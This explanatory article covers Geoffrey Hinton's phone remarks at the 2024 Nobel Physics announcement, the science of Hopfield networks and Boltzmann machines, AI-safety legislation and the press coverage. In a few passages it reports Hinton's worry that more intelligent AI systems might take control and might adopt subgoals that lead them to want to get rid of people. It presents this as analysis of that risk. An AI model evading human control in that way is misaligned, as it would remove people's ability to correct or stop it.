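# Geoffrey Hinton's phone remarks at the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics announcement

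## The prize and Hinton's public warnings before October 2024

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto for work that underlies modern artificial intelligence. Officials reached Hinton by phone during the press conference, and he told reporters he was worried that the outcome might be "systems more intelligent than us that eventually take control". ABC News' *Pioneers in artificial intelligence win the Nobel Prize in physics* and newspapers around the world carried the remark the same day.

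In the remark, Hinton expressed a fear that superintelligence would lead to loss of control. Superintelligence is the field's term for AI that surpasses the abilities of even the smartest people, and loss of control is its term for a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. By October 2024, Hinton had been voicing such fears in public for about a year and a half.

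Hinton, then 76, was an unusual physics laureate. He had studied experimental psychology at Cambridge and taken a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh. At a press conference that evening, he said he had dropped physics after his first year at university because he "couldn't do the complicated math" (University of Toronto, *Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in Physics*, 2024). Journalists often call him the "godfather of AI". He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

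### The work the Academy honoured

The two men received the prize for "foundational discoveries and inventions" that made it possible for neural networks to learn from data, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), which lists the prize money as 11 million Swedish kronor (about a million dollars), shared equally.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. A training procedure feeds it examples and strengthens or weakens the connections until the results are right, so nobody has to write a rule for recognising a cat, for example. The idea dates from the 1940s. In a 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out what the simple networks of the time could not do. Funding then dried up, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics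 2024* (2024), and the field revived only in the 1980s.

Hopfield's contribution to the revival, in 1982, was a network that works as a memory. Each node is either on (1) or off (0), and each pair of nodes shares a connection with a weight. The weight is high if the two nodes tend to be on together in the patterns that the network stores. The network as a whole has an energy, which Hopfield took over from the physics of magnets:

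E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the states of two nodes, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and the sum runs over all pairs. The nodes update one at a time. Each adds up the weights of its connections to nodes that are on, then switches on if the total is positive and off if it is negative. No such switch can raise the energy, so the network settles into a state where no further switch would lower it. These states are the stored patterns. Hopfield compared the process to a ball rolling through a landscape into the nearest valley, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) repeats the comparison for general readers.

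Three nodes are enough to show how a network can recover a stored pattern from part of it. In *Boltzmann Machines*, his Nobel lecture that December, Hinton (2024) used a small network that includes three nodes, labelled here A, B and C, with connections of 3 between A and B, 3 between B and C, and −1 between A and C. If the stored pattern has all three on and the network starts from a damaged copy in which C is off, the energy is −3. C receives 3 from B and −1 from A, a total of 2, so it switches on, which restores the pattern and lowers the energy to −5.

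The trouble is that a network like this can get stuck. Hinton's example also has a resting point at −4, and because the nodes only ever move downhill, a network that lands there never reaches the better state at −5. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, a former student of Hopfield's, dealt with this between 1983 and 1985 by making the nodes noisy. A strong positive input still turns a node on almost every time, but a weak one leaves the result closer to a coin toss. The network can now climb out of a shallow valley. It also never comes to rest in a single state. What settles down, after a long enough run, is the share of time that it spends in each state, and that share depends on the energy alone:

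P(state) ∝ exp(−E/T)

The formula comes from the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, after whom the Boltzmann machine is named. The temperature T here sets the amount of noise. At T = 1, the state with energy −5 is exp(5)/exp(4) = e, or about 2.7, times as likely as the state with energy −4. The ratio is about 7.4 at T = 0.5 and about 1.1 at T = 10, where the energies hardly matter.

Hinton and Sejnowski also used the network for a different purpose. Its visible nodes hold the data, such as the pixels of an image, and training can make its hidden nodes represent what could have produced the data. In Hinton's example, a line drawing of a cube, the visible nodes register flat lines on the page, and the hidden nodes can come to represent the three-dimensional edges that would produce those lines.

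The program learns the weights by alternating between a "wake" phase and a "sleep" phase. In the wake phase, it fixes a real image on the visible nodes, runs the hidden nodes until the probabilities settle, and slightly increases the weight between any two connected nodes that are both on. In the sleep phase, it fixes nothing, so the network produces its own images, and the program slightly decreases the weight between any two connected nodes that are both on. If two connected nodes are on together 60% of the time with real images and 40% of the time in the sleep phase, the increases exceed the decreases, so the weight rises and the pair comes on together more often in the next sleep phase. Once the two frequencies match for every connected pair, the weights stop changing, and by then the network's own images resemble the real ones.

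Adjusting each weight requires only those two frequencies, which nodes can measure locally. Hinton recalled that he and Sejnowski were "completely convinced" the brain must work this way and expected a Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine for it.

### What today's models owe to it

Today's leading AI models are not Boltzmann machines. The original version was far too slow because each learning step had to wait for the probabilities to settle twice, once in the wake phase and once in the sleep phase. About seventeen years later, Hinton found that removing the connections among hidden nodes made the wake phase almost instantaneous, and that a shortcut called contrastive divergence could replace the sleep phase. This restricted Boltzmann machine was practical enough that Netflix combined it with other methods to predict which films its users would like.

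Its larger effect was indirect. Around 2000, many researchers thought that training networks with many densely connected layers was hopeless. In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues trained such networks one layer at a time, treating each layer as a restricted Boltzmann machine. They then tuned the whole network with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to find how much each connection contributed to it. In 2009 Hinton's students showed that networks prepared this way beat existing methods at recognising fragments of speech, and by 2012 Google was using them on Android phones. Researchers then found other ways to set the starting weights and stopped using Boltzmann machines. In the lecture Hinton called them "historical enzymes" because they had helped a reaction along and were no longer needed.

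Hinton said in the same lecture that all neural networks now use backpropagation. He also contributed to it, through a 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that the three reinvented a method others had already applied to related problems, and credits them mainly with showing what it could do in networks with hidden nodes.

A critic writing in 3:16 AM's *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…* complained that Boltzmann machines play no real part in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and that the Nobel organisation had hyped the work with applications it never had. The critic is right about language models, and Hinton would probably not dispute the point, but the claim about applications goes too far, given the machines' use in film recommendations and phones. The Boltzmann machine can fairly be credited with helping to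 persuade researchers that deep networks could be trained at all, and it was an early example of a program that generates new data after learning from examples. The remaining difference between the early networks and large language models is mostly scale. Hopfield's 1982 network had 30 nodes and 435 connections, while by the time of the prize a large language model could have more than a trillion adjustable numbers.

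### From "not inconceivable" to the California bill

For most of his career Hinton did not expect machines to overtake people in his lifetime. In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He laughed, put the figure somewhere between zero and 100 percent, and said it was "not inconceivable". Newspapers were still repeating the phrase on the day of the prize, including Inquirer in the AFP story *Nobel laureates sound AI alarm*. The phrase is weaker than it looks in print, because Hinton was declining to rule out the possibility and had just been talking about what Vladimir Putin might do with autonomous weapons. His comments on timing were more telling. He used to think general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, and now thought it might be 20 or less.

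On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google, where he had worked part-time for a decade. Some readers took the article to mean that he had left to attack the company. Hinton corrected this the same day in a post that Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google to speak about AI's dangers* (2023) reproduced. He wrote that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly".

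In *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter than humans*, Hamilton (2023) reported an interview in which Hinton explained why he had "suddenly switched" his views. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the technology behind ChatGPT had, by Hinton's figures, between 500 billion and a trillion, at most a hundredth as many. Yet Hinton said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He inferred that such systems might have a better learning algorithm than the brain does. He added that copies of a digital system can share what they have learned almost instantly.

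The inference from the count is weak. GPT-4 had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that alone might explain how much it knew, even if its way of learning was no better than ours. Hinton answered the old complaint that neural networks need enormous amounts of data by saying that, once trained, they learn new things quickly. The point about copying is much harder to answer, because people cannot transfer their training to one another in a few seconds.

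That May, he told the BBC that, as far as he could tell, AI systems were not yet more intelligent than people. "But I think they soon may be", he said, in a line quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*. At a conference two days after the *Times* article, he said "I'm sounding the alarm", and MIT Sloan reported that he now saw AI as a relatively imminent "existential threat". This became his usual term for the danger that AI more intelligent than people takes over or wipes them out. He also worried about misuse in elections and war, and suggested an international agreement modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

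The phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" comes from an open letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,000 researchers and technologists called for a six-month pause in AI development. Hinton did not sign the letter, but the phrase is often attributed to him. The AFP story, for example, uses it to describe what he left Google to warn about.

Hinton did sign the next statement, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio first among the signers, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement was general enough for the heads of leading AI companies to sign, but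 it committed nobody to much and did not specify what governments should do.

In 2024, Hinton backed a California bill known as SB 1047. Under the bill, developers of models that cost over $100 million to train would have had to test them for the ability to cause critical harm and put safeguards in place, and employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The provision most directly related to loss of control would have required developers to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

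Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". The bill required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. The four professors focused on misuse, such as attacks on infrastructure and the development of weapons, and said that AI agents acting without human direction make such risks worse. They thought some of the catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades". They replied to investors who dismissed the risks as science fiction that, if so, companies should not mind being held accountable. That argument is a little hasty, since testing costs companies money whether or not the danger is real. Their better answer was that large developers had already voluntarily promised many of the same measures.

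Hinton also issued his own statement, asking for "legislation with real teeth". In September he joined employees of leading AI companies in another letter supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The state senate had passed the bill by 29 votes to 9.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which Hinton had supported, on 29 September, nine days before the prize. Newsom accepted much of Hinton's premise. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message. But he objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and so give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic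 functions, even if no one was using the model in a high-risk setting.

### Ellen Moons's remarks at the announcement

When the Academy announced the prize, Ellen Moons, who chaired the Nobel Committee for Physics, mentioned the risks before Hinton did. She said that the rapid development of machine learning had "raised concerns about our future", and that people share a responsibility to use it "in a safe and ethical way". The Star's *Nobel prize in physics goes to machine learning pioneers* (2024) presents this as her answer to a question. DW's *Nobel Prize* (2024) and the dpa report in MIA's *Nobel Prize in Physics goes to researchers in machine learning* (2024) make it part of her presentation of the laureates' work, which is more likely because DW also describes Hinton as echoing her. He echoed her only in part, since her quoted words are about how people use the technology and don't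 mention people losing control of it.

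## What Hinton said by phone on 8 October 2024

Hinton was more or less asleep in a California hotel room when the Academy called. His phone was face down and muted, and he noticed the call only because he saw a slit of light, as he recalled that December in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. He wondered whether it was a hoax, but the call came from Sweden and several people on the line had Swedish accents. He then had two phone conversations that day, one with Academy officials and reporters during the live press conference and one with Adam Smith, who recorded the first-reactions interview for the Nobel Prize website.

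### The press-conference call

An Academy official first asked Hinton how he felt. "I'm flabbergasted," he said, adding that he'd had no idea this would happen (Dailymotion, 2024). It was about three in the morning where he was, and he thought he would have to cancel an MRI scan that day. The Dailymotion news video then cuts to the middle of a later answer, as does the clip from Reuters (2024), so the order of the remaining questions is uncertain.

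One questioner asked Hinton about the future of the technology. AI Sweden's *Nobel Prize in physics and chemistry for groundbreaking AI research* (2024) has the longest unbroken text of his reply. He said AI would have a huge influence, comparable with the Industrial Revolution, but "it's going to exceed people in intellectual ability" rather than physical strength. He added, "We have no experience of what it's like to have things smarter than us." He then said health care would get much better, almost all industries would become more efficient, and people with an AI assistant would do the same work in much less time. After describing these benefits, he mentioned possible bad consequences, above all "the threat of these things getting out of control".

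The published wordings differ slightly, but not in ways that change what he meant. The AP story that ABC News carried has "would be comparable", while AI Sweden and Live Science's *'It will be comparable with the industrial revolution'* (2024) have "will be", which fits better with the unhedged predictions around it. A DW report in The Wire's *John Hopfield, Geoffrey Hinton Awarded Physics Nobel For Research Into Machine Learning* (2024) quotes him as saying "Machine learning will exceed people in intellectual abilities", but this looks like a reporter's paraphrase.

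Hinton also said that he used GPT-4 whenever he wanted to know the answer to anything. He didn't totally trust it, because it can hallucinate (state falsehoods as if they were facts). According to ABC News, he said that "on almost everything it's a not very good expert" and that he found this very useful. In May 2025 he still called GPT-4 a not very good expert at everything, and admitted that he tended to believe it when he should probably be suspicious, Business Today (2025) reported. By October 2026 he was using GPT for research, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview. He had discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with it, and within minutes it had designed an experiment, run the code and returned results, work that would once have taken about a week.

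### Two kinds of regret

Hinton's most widely reported remark was his reply to a question about regret. The BBC's *'Godfather of AI' shares Nobel Physics Prize* (2024) reports that someone asked him whether he regretted his life's work, as he had told a journalist the year before. The question slightly overstated the *New York Times*'s 2023 report, which said that "a part of him" now regretted it. Calma (2024) keeps that qualification in *Scientists who built ‘foundation’ for AI awarded Nobel Prize*.

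Hinton answered by distinguishing two kinds of regret, and Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024) gives the fullest account of the distinction. One kind is guilt over doing something "you knew you shouldn't have done". The other is regret about something you would do again in the same circumstances, but which "may in the end not turn out well". He said he had the second kind, then explained what might turn out badly by describing his worry about AI systems taking control.

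The shorter reports left out much of this. The AFP version in The Star, *Duo wins Physics Nobel for key breakthroughs in AI* (2024), included his statement that he would do the same again but omitted the two kinds of regret. The AP story included only the worry. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity* used an ellipsis to join the worry to the end of his answer about AI's future, and presented the result as a statement to *The Washington Post*. It did not mention that anyone had asked him about regret.

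Hinton has kept to the distinction since. In December 2024 he again denied any guilty regret but said he wished he had thought about safety earlier, rdnewsnow reported. *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025) reports a conversation a year later in which he explained why. He said that while he was helping to develop AI, he thought it would be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks", and that with the same knowledge he would do the same thing again. He regretted "a bit" that AI was coming faster than expected, perhaps too fast for people to work out how to coexist with it.

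That defence depends on what he knew at the time. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2023 that a few people had believed machines could become smarter than people, but that he had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more. So he knew of the idea and was mistaken about the timing. This is a good answer to the charge that he knowingly did wrong, but a weaker one to the charge that he should have thought harder about the risks. His two kinds of regret don't cover that second charge, though his wish that he had thought about safety earlier comes close to conceding it.

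He also told Sun's interviewer that without him the field might have been delayed by "a week or two". That seems too modest. Hinton has often recalled that for a long time people thought his work was nonsense, and when few people are willing to work on something, losing one of them matters more. His vaguer claim in 2023, that somebody else would have done it eventually, is much easier to believe.

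Hinton's tone darkened in 2026. In January he told BBC Newsnight that he was "very sad" about what AI had become, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). In November he made the remark that TechRadar used as a headline, *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’*. This went further than the fear of a bad outcome he had expressed on the press-conference call, because he was now considering that the whole technology might have been a mistake. It is still the second kind of regret, since a technology can turn out to be a mistake even if its inventors did not know better at the time.

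### The prediction and the worry

Hinton made two claims on the call with very different degrees of confidence. That machines would exceed people in intellectual ability was a prediction, and he didn't hedge it. That they would take control was a worry, and he put "might" in front of it. (The BBC's version has a second "might", so that the systems "might eventually take control", which makes the worry sound fainter than it does in the other reports.)

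The worry doesn't follow from the prediction alone. Chess programs have been better than any person for decades without threatening anybody. To predict loss of control, one also has to explain why the systems would act against people's wishes and why people would fail to stop them. The published accounts of the call contain neither explanation. Hinton gave a version of the first in September 2026, around the time he briefed US senators. He said that an AI given a goal works out subgoals, or steps on the way, and that some of these might "cause it to want to get rid of people", even without a malicious user (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). His worry depends on whether systems would in fact arrive at such subgoals, and anyone who thinks that training can reliably rule them out can accept Hinton's prediction without sharing his worry.

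Hinton gave no date or probability in any published account of the call. The BBC's story includes his estimate of a "probability of half" that people will have to confront AI trying to take over in five to 20 years, but he had said that in an interview earlier in 2024. Readers could easily have mistaken it for part of that day's remarks.

### How far the Industrial Revolution comparison goes

The comparison works well for the economics. Steam engines did the work of muscles more cheaply, so output per worker rose, but the gains went first to whoever owned the engines. Hinton expects the same of AI. On the call he mentioned only the gains in productivity, but earlier that year he had told the BBC that the money would go to the rich and not to people who lost their jobs, and that Britain would need a universal basic income. Ma (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive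 unemployment and send…*, reported that he predicted both mass unemployment and soaring profits, which he blames on the economic system rather than the technology.

The comparison works less well for what happens to the workers afterwards. When steam made physical strength less valuable, workers could move into jobs that needed judgement, including running the machines. If machines also become better at judgement, it is much less clear where people should go. Some work would remain, because customers will want a person for certain things and computing power costs money, but the history of steam gives no reason to think it would pay well.

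The comparison with the Industrial Revolution fails completely when it comes to control. A locomotive is far stronger than its driver, but the driver stays in control by doing the thinking. People have always controlled stronger things, such as horses, by being cleverer than they are. A machine that exceeds people in intellect takes away that advantage. Hinton seems to have seen this himself, since immediately after making the comparison he said that we have no experience of things smarter than us, although people do have experience of an industrial revolution.

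The prediction has held up well so far. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on the day Hinton spoke at a conference in New York in late May 2026, an AI had proved one of Paul Erdős's theorems with a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it. Hinton told the audience that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade, a timeline that already looks cautious.

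### Climate change, safety spending and Asilomar

In the first-reactions interview (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Geoffrey Hinton*), Smith asked what should be done to allay the fears that Hinton and others had expressed. Hinton said that with climate change, everybody knows we need to stop burning carbon, but the political will is missing. With AI, he said, "we have much less idea of what's going to happen" or of what to do about it. He said he wished he had a simple recipe, but he didn't.

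He called the present "a kind of bifurcation point in history", a mathematical term for a point at which a small change can send a system down a quite different path. He said people needed to work out "in the next few years" whether there was a way to deal with the existential threat of AI taking over. This was the closest he came to giving a date on 8 October, and it was a deadline for research rather than a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Two years later he thought there might be one or two years left to prepare, so he had at least not moved the deadline back.

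His one concrete proposal was that governments should "force the big companies" to devote far more of their resources to safety research, so that firms like OpenAI couldn't put it "on the back burner". This makes sense because, although governments don't know the remedy as they do for climate change, they can still order companies to pay for the search. But it is hard to decide what counts as safety research. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is safety work that also makes the chatbot a better product, so a company could meet a spending target largely by relabelling what it already does.

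No major law has taken up what Hinton asked for in 2024. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The European Union's AI Act goes further for the most capable general-purpose models, requiring developers to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and keep them secure. Complying with these laws costs money, some of which pays for safety staff. But neither law sets an amount or share of resources for safety research, and testing a finished model is different from researching how to control a much more capable one.

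Hinton has since called for stronger regulation. In December 2024 he was still saying that only government regulation would make large companies invest more in safety, according to Proto Thema (2024). By October 2026, 虎嗅网 reported, he wanted something like the approval process for new drugs, in which a developer would have to supply evidence of safety, and independent experts would have to assess it, before a model went on sale. This would shift the burden of proof onto the companies. It is also hard to reconcile with what he told Smith in 2024, that nobody knew how to keep control of these systems, because a drug regulator knows roughly what a good trial looks like. If nobody knows how to control them yet, an honest regulator would have to reject the most capable models, and the approval process would amount to a pause, even though Hinton says AI development can't be stopped.

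Smith then suggested a parallel with the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms). Hinton agreed that it was "a good model to look at" and was impressed that the scientists had reached agreement themselves. He thought it would be "a lot harder" with AI because AI has many more practical applications than what the biologists were trying to control.

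The history supports him on both points. Paul Berg, who shared the 1980 chemistry prize for his work on recombinant DNA, considered it crucial that the scientists themselves had raised the concerns. Tirrell recounts in *With AI warning, Nobel winner joins ranks of laureates who’ve cautioned about…* that their openness won them public tolerance and let them keep working while they looked for ways to prevent harm. But most of those scientists worked in universities and depended on public money, so a funding agency could enforce the agreed rules. The leading AI developers are competing companies. In October 2026 Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. That call falls some way short of Asilomar, where the people who agreed on the precautions would have to follow them.

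Berg also said in 2001 that the dangers he and his colleagues had feared turned out not to exist. A sceptic could fairly use this against Hinton. But the biologists learned it from years of experiments that they began carefully, and the precautions were a small burden compared with what they might have prevented.

### Whether the models understand

When Smith asked whether the prize would make a difference, Hinton said he hoped it would make him more credible "when I say these things really do understand what they're saying". He said that the school of linguistics that comes from Noam Chomsky thinks it is "complete nonsense" to say that the models understand.

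Chomsky's school holds that children are born with a capacity for grammar, which is why they can learn a language from fairly little speech. A language model starts without that capacity and needs vastly more text. In the school's view, the model learns statistical patterns in the text and could also learn patterns that no human language has, so its fluency is weak evidence about language and no evidence of understanding. Hinton replied that neural networks are now much better at processing language than anything the school has ever produced.

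He is right about that, but his reply answers only part of the objection. Chomsky's followers wanted to explain how people acquire language, and most weren't trying to build a machine that could use it. A system can outperform their theories at using language and still work quite differently from a person. Hinton's reply does undermine the older suspicion that a network with no built-in grammar could never handle language properly.

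Mistakes don't settle whether a language model understands language either. In May 2025 Hinton asked GPT-4 how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. GPT-4 answered two, and Hinton was surprised that it still got this wrong. The answer is one, because the brothers' two sisters are Sally and one other girl. Business Today gave the right number but explained that the one sister was "Sally herself", and nobody would conclude from that error that the journalist doesn't understand English.

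By 2026 the public argument had shifted from grammar to experience. Hinton was saying that companies were creating "beings", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that they were creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings. Marcus cited Pope Leo XIV, who had said that week that true comprehension comes from experience. The two sides mean different things by understanding. If it means being able to use what one has read to answer new questions and solve new problems, the evidence now strongly supports Hinton. A new proof of an Erdős theorem, for example, is hard to explain as memorising the internet, which is Marcus's account. If understanding requires having lived through something, nothing a model does could prove it, and the question is as open as it was in 2024.

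Lichtenberg writes that if Hinton is wrong about beings, much of the urgency goes away, but that doesn't seem right. Hinton's fear about subgoals requires a system that is good at achieving the goals it is given, whether or not it feels anything.

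## How the remarks were reported and disputed in the weeks after

Few people heard the press-conference call itself. Most read about it in a short news story, and newsrooms made different cuts.

### From the call to the headlines

AFP's story, which Inquirer ran as "Nobel laureates sound AI alarm", accurately quoted Hinton's worry about control, including the word "might", but left out everything he had said about health care and productivity. It also reported that Hopfield had joined Hinton in calling for a deeper understanding of AI systems. That claim seems to rest on Hopfield's guess about Hinton's view. The longer AFP report in CGTN's *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* (2024) says Hopfield told an audience at Princeton that he, "and I think Geoffrey Hinton also", would advocate understanding. Hinton himself had asked that day for research on keeping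 control.

Firstpost made a worse change by replacing Hinton's "might" with "will". He had said that the outcome "might be systems more intelligent than us that eventually take control". The headline of Firstpost's *'AI will eventually take control'* (2024) turned his worry into a forecast as firm as his prediction about intellect. Lack of space doesn't excuse this, since Popular Science kept "might" in a nine-word subheading. The Firstpost article also has "will" in its version of the full quotation. Oddly, it covers more of the call than AFP's does, including the benefits and both kinds of regret.

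The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Who Regretted His Life’s Work Wins Nobel Prize* includes nothing from the call, so its readers did not learn that Hinton had said that morning he would do the same again. Its evidence of regret is what he called "the normal excuse" in the *New York Times* in 2023, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

City AM's *British ‘godfather of AI’ awarded Nobel prize* merged the press-conference call and the first-reactions interview into a single "audio clip" from the Nobel Prize organisation. The Nobel Prize Outreach transcript of the interview contains neither the remarks on productivity nor the sentence about systems that "eventually take control". Hinton had said that sentence in reply to a reporter who asked about regret. City AM left out the reporter's question, so Adam Smith's later question about what to do looks like a follow-up to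 a general warning. City AM called Hinton "Hilton" at one point, but its wording is close to what he said, so this did less harm than Firstpost's change.

Other journalists used older material in their reports. Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, relied heavily on interviews from 2023, such as one in which Hinton said he couldn't see "a path that guarantees safety". Yet on the day of the prize he told the Globe and Mail that he wanted to emphasise the "tremendous good" AI would do, and that this was why nobody would ever stop its development. The University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world* reproduces the remark. His comment to the Globe and Mail changes how the warnings read, since he was asking for safer development and did not expect anyone to end it.

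### "One of my students fired Sam Altman"

Hinton, who had slept for about two hours, spoke to reporters again later on 8 October at an online press conference held by the University of Toronto. He thanked his mentors and his students, then added, "I'm particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman." Hetzner (2024) focused on this remark in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he’s proud his*. The University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024) quotes his thanks to his students but stops just before the sentence about Altman.

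The student was Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member. In November 2023, he and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. Staff threatened to leave en masse, Sutskever changed his mind and signed a letter supporting Altman, and Altman returned within days.

When a reporter asked Hinton to explain, he said that OpenAI had set out to develop better-than-human AI and ensure it was safe, but that Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits". OpenAI responded that it was "proud of delivering the most capable and safest AI systems" and that it safely served hundreds of millions of people a week, according to ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment*. OpenAI was defending its products rather than its chief executive's priorities, which Hinton had criticised.

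Hinton's explanation suggests that Sutskever acted for the sake of safety, but there is little evidence for that. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal and found that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" but from a loss of trust. This finding should be treated with some caution because a committee of OpenAI's board had hired the firm. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave much the same reason. Fortune (2024) reported her saying that he had withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it.

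Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. He confirmed that he had written a memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying", and said he had backtracked to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman testified the next day that he was honest and trustworthy (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Hinton was proud of something that Sutskever had come to regret. Hinton may still be right about Altman's priorities, and a board that can't trust its chief executive will struggle to oversee safety.

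At the press conference, Hinton also proposed that "our best young researchers, or many of them" work on AI safety, and that governments force large companies to provide the computing facilities those researchers would need. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told ABC News that even a fairly modest AI system takes resources "well beyond those of your typical research university".

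This proposal is better than Hinton's suggestion to Smith that morning that companies should spend more on safety research themselves. A regulator can count hours of computing time, and a company would find it harder to relabel product work as safety research if outsiders chose the experiments. Someone would still have to decide which outsiders got the time.

### Hopfield's warning

John Hopfield, then 91, spoke the same day by video from England to an audience at Princeton. He called the lack of understanding of how modern AI works "very, very unnerving".

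Hopfield's reasons differed from Hinton's. Hinton told the Toronto press conference that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones, which made him wonder whether AI would take over once it was smarter than people. Hopfield said he had watched the rise of nuclear physics and biological engineering and was used to technologies that could do both good and harm. But as a physicist, he was unnerved by something he didn't understand well enough to know its limits. He said that when many parts interact, nobody can be sure whether "some spontaneous but unwanted thing is lying hidden in the works". CGTN reports that his example was ice-nine, a crystal in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is meant to help soldiers cope with mud but freezes the world's oceans.

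Hopfield's own network shows what he meant. Someone who knows all 435 weights in the 30-node version still has to work out where it will settle among 2³⁰ possible states, or just over a billion. Some of the resting states may be patterns that nobody stored. A computer can check all the states of a network this small, but not those of a large language model.

The argument shows that people don't know what such a system might do, but not that it will do something terrible. It supports the remedy Hopfield asked for, which was to understand the systems better. He came closer to Hinton's view when he said he worried about anything bigger and faster than people that could outrun them. "Now, can you peacefully inhabit with me? I don't know", he said, in the version that Caltech published.

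Princeton University's *Princeton's John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024) covers the risks in a single sentence, in which Hopfield compares AI with gene editing a few decades ago, when he and other scientists helped to draw up ethical limits. Hopfield had gone further than Hinton in one respect. Aguirre (2024) pointed out in *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners* that Hopfield had signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause.

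### Earlier laureates who warned

For CNN, Tirrell compared Hinton with other laureates who had warned about their own work. Frédéric Joliot, who shared the 1935 chemistry prize for making artificial radioactive atoms, predicted "transmutations of an explosive type" in his Nobel lecture. Ten years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Joliot also feared such a reaction might spread to all the elements of the planet, which has not happened.

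Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that microbes would become resistant to penicillin. Antibiotic resistance caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019, according to the World Health Organization. Fleming thought the danger would come from people taking too little of the drug. Jeffrey Gerber, an infectious diseases physician in Philadelphia, told CNN that the more common problem is people getting antibiotics they don't need.

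Paul Berg's fears about recombinant DNA proved unfounded, as he later said. But he was right to be careful in his 1980 lecture on gene therapy, which he said had "many pitfalls and unknowns". A 17-year-old died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. Berg also ended the lecture by calling for the work to proceed, and gene therapies are now approved for sickle cell disease and some inherited forms of blindness.

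Jennifer Doudna, who shared the 2020 chemistry prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, urged much greater care with genetic changes that children would inherit. Because this was advice rather than a forecast, later events can't easily prove it right or wrong.

This record gives Hinton only limited support. CNN picked laureates who had issued warnings, and people tend to remember the warnings that came true, so the list can't show how often such warnings are right. The evidence behind each warning is more informative. Fleming knew that microbes could become resistant in the laboratory and occasionally had in patients. Joliot was extrapolating from reactions he had produced to one that nobody had produced. Hinton had a trend in what AI could do and an argument about control, which puts him closer to Joliot, whose worst fear did not come true.

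### Whether it was physics

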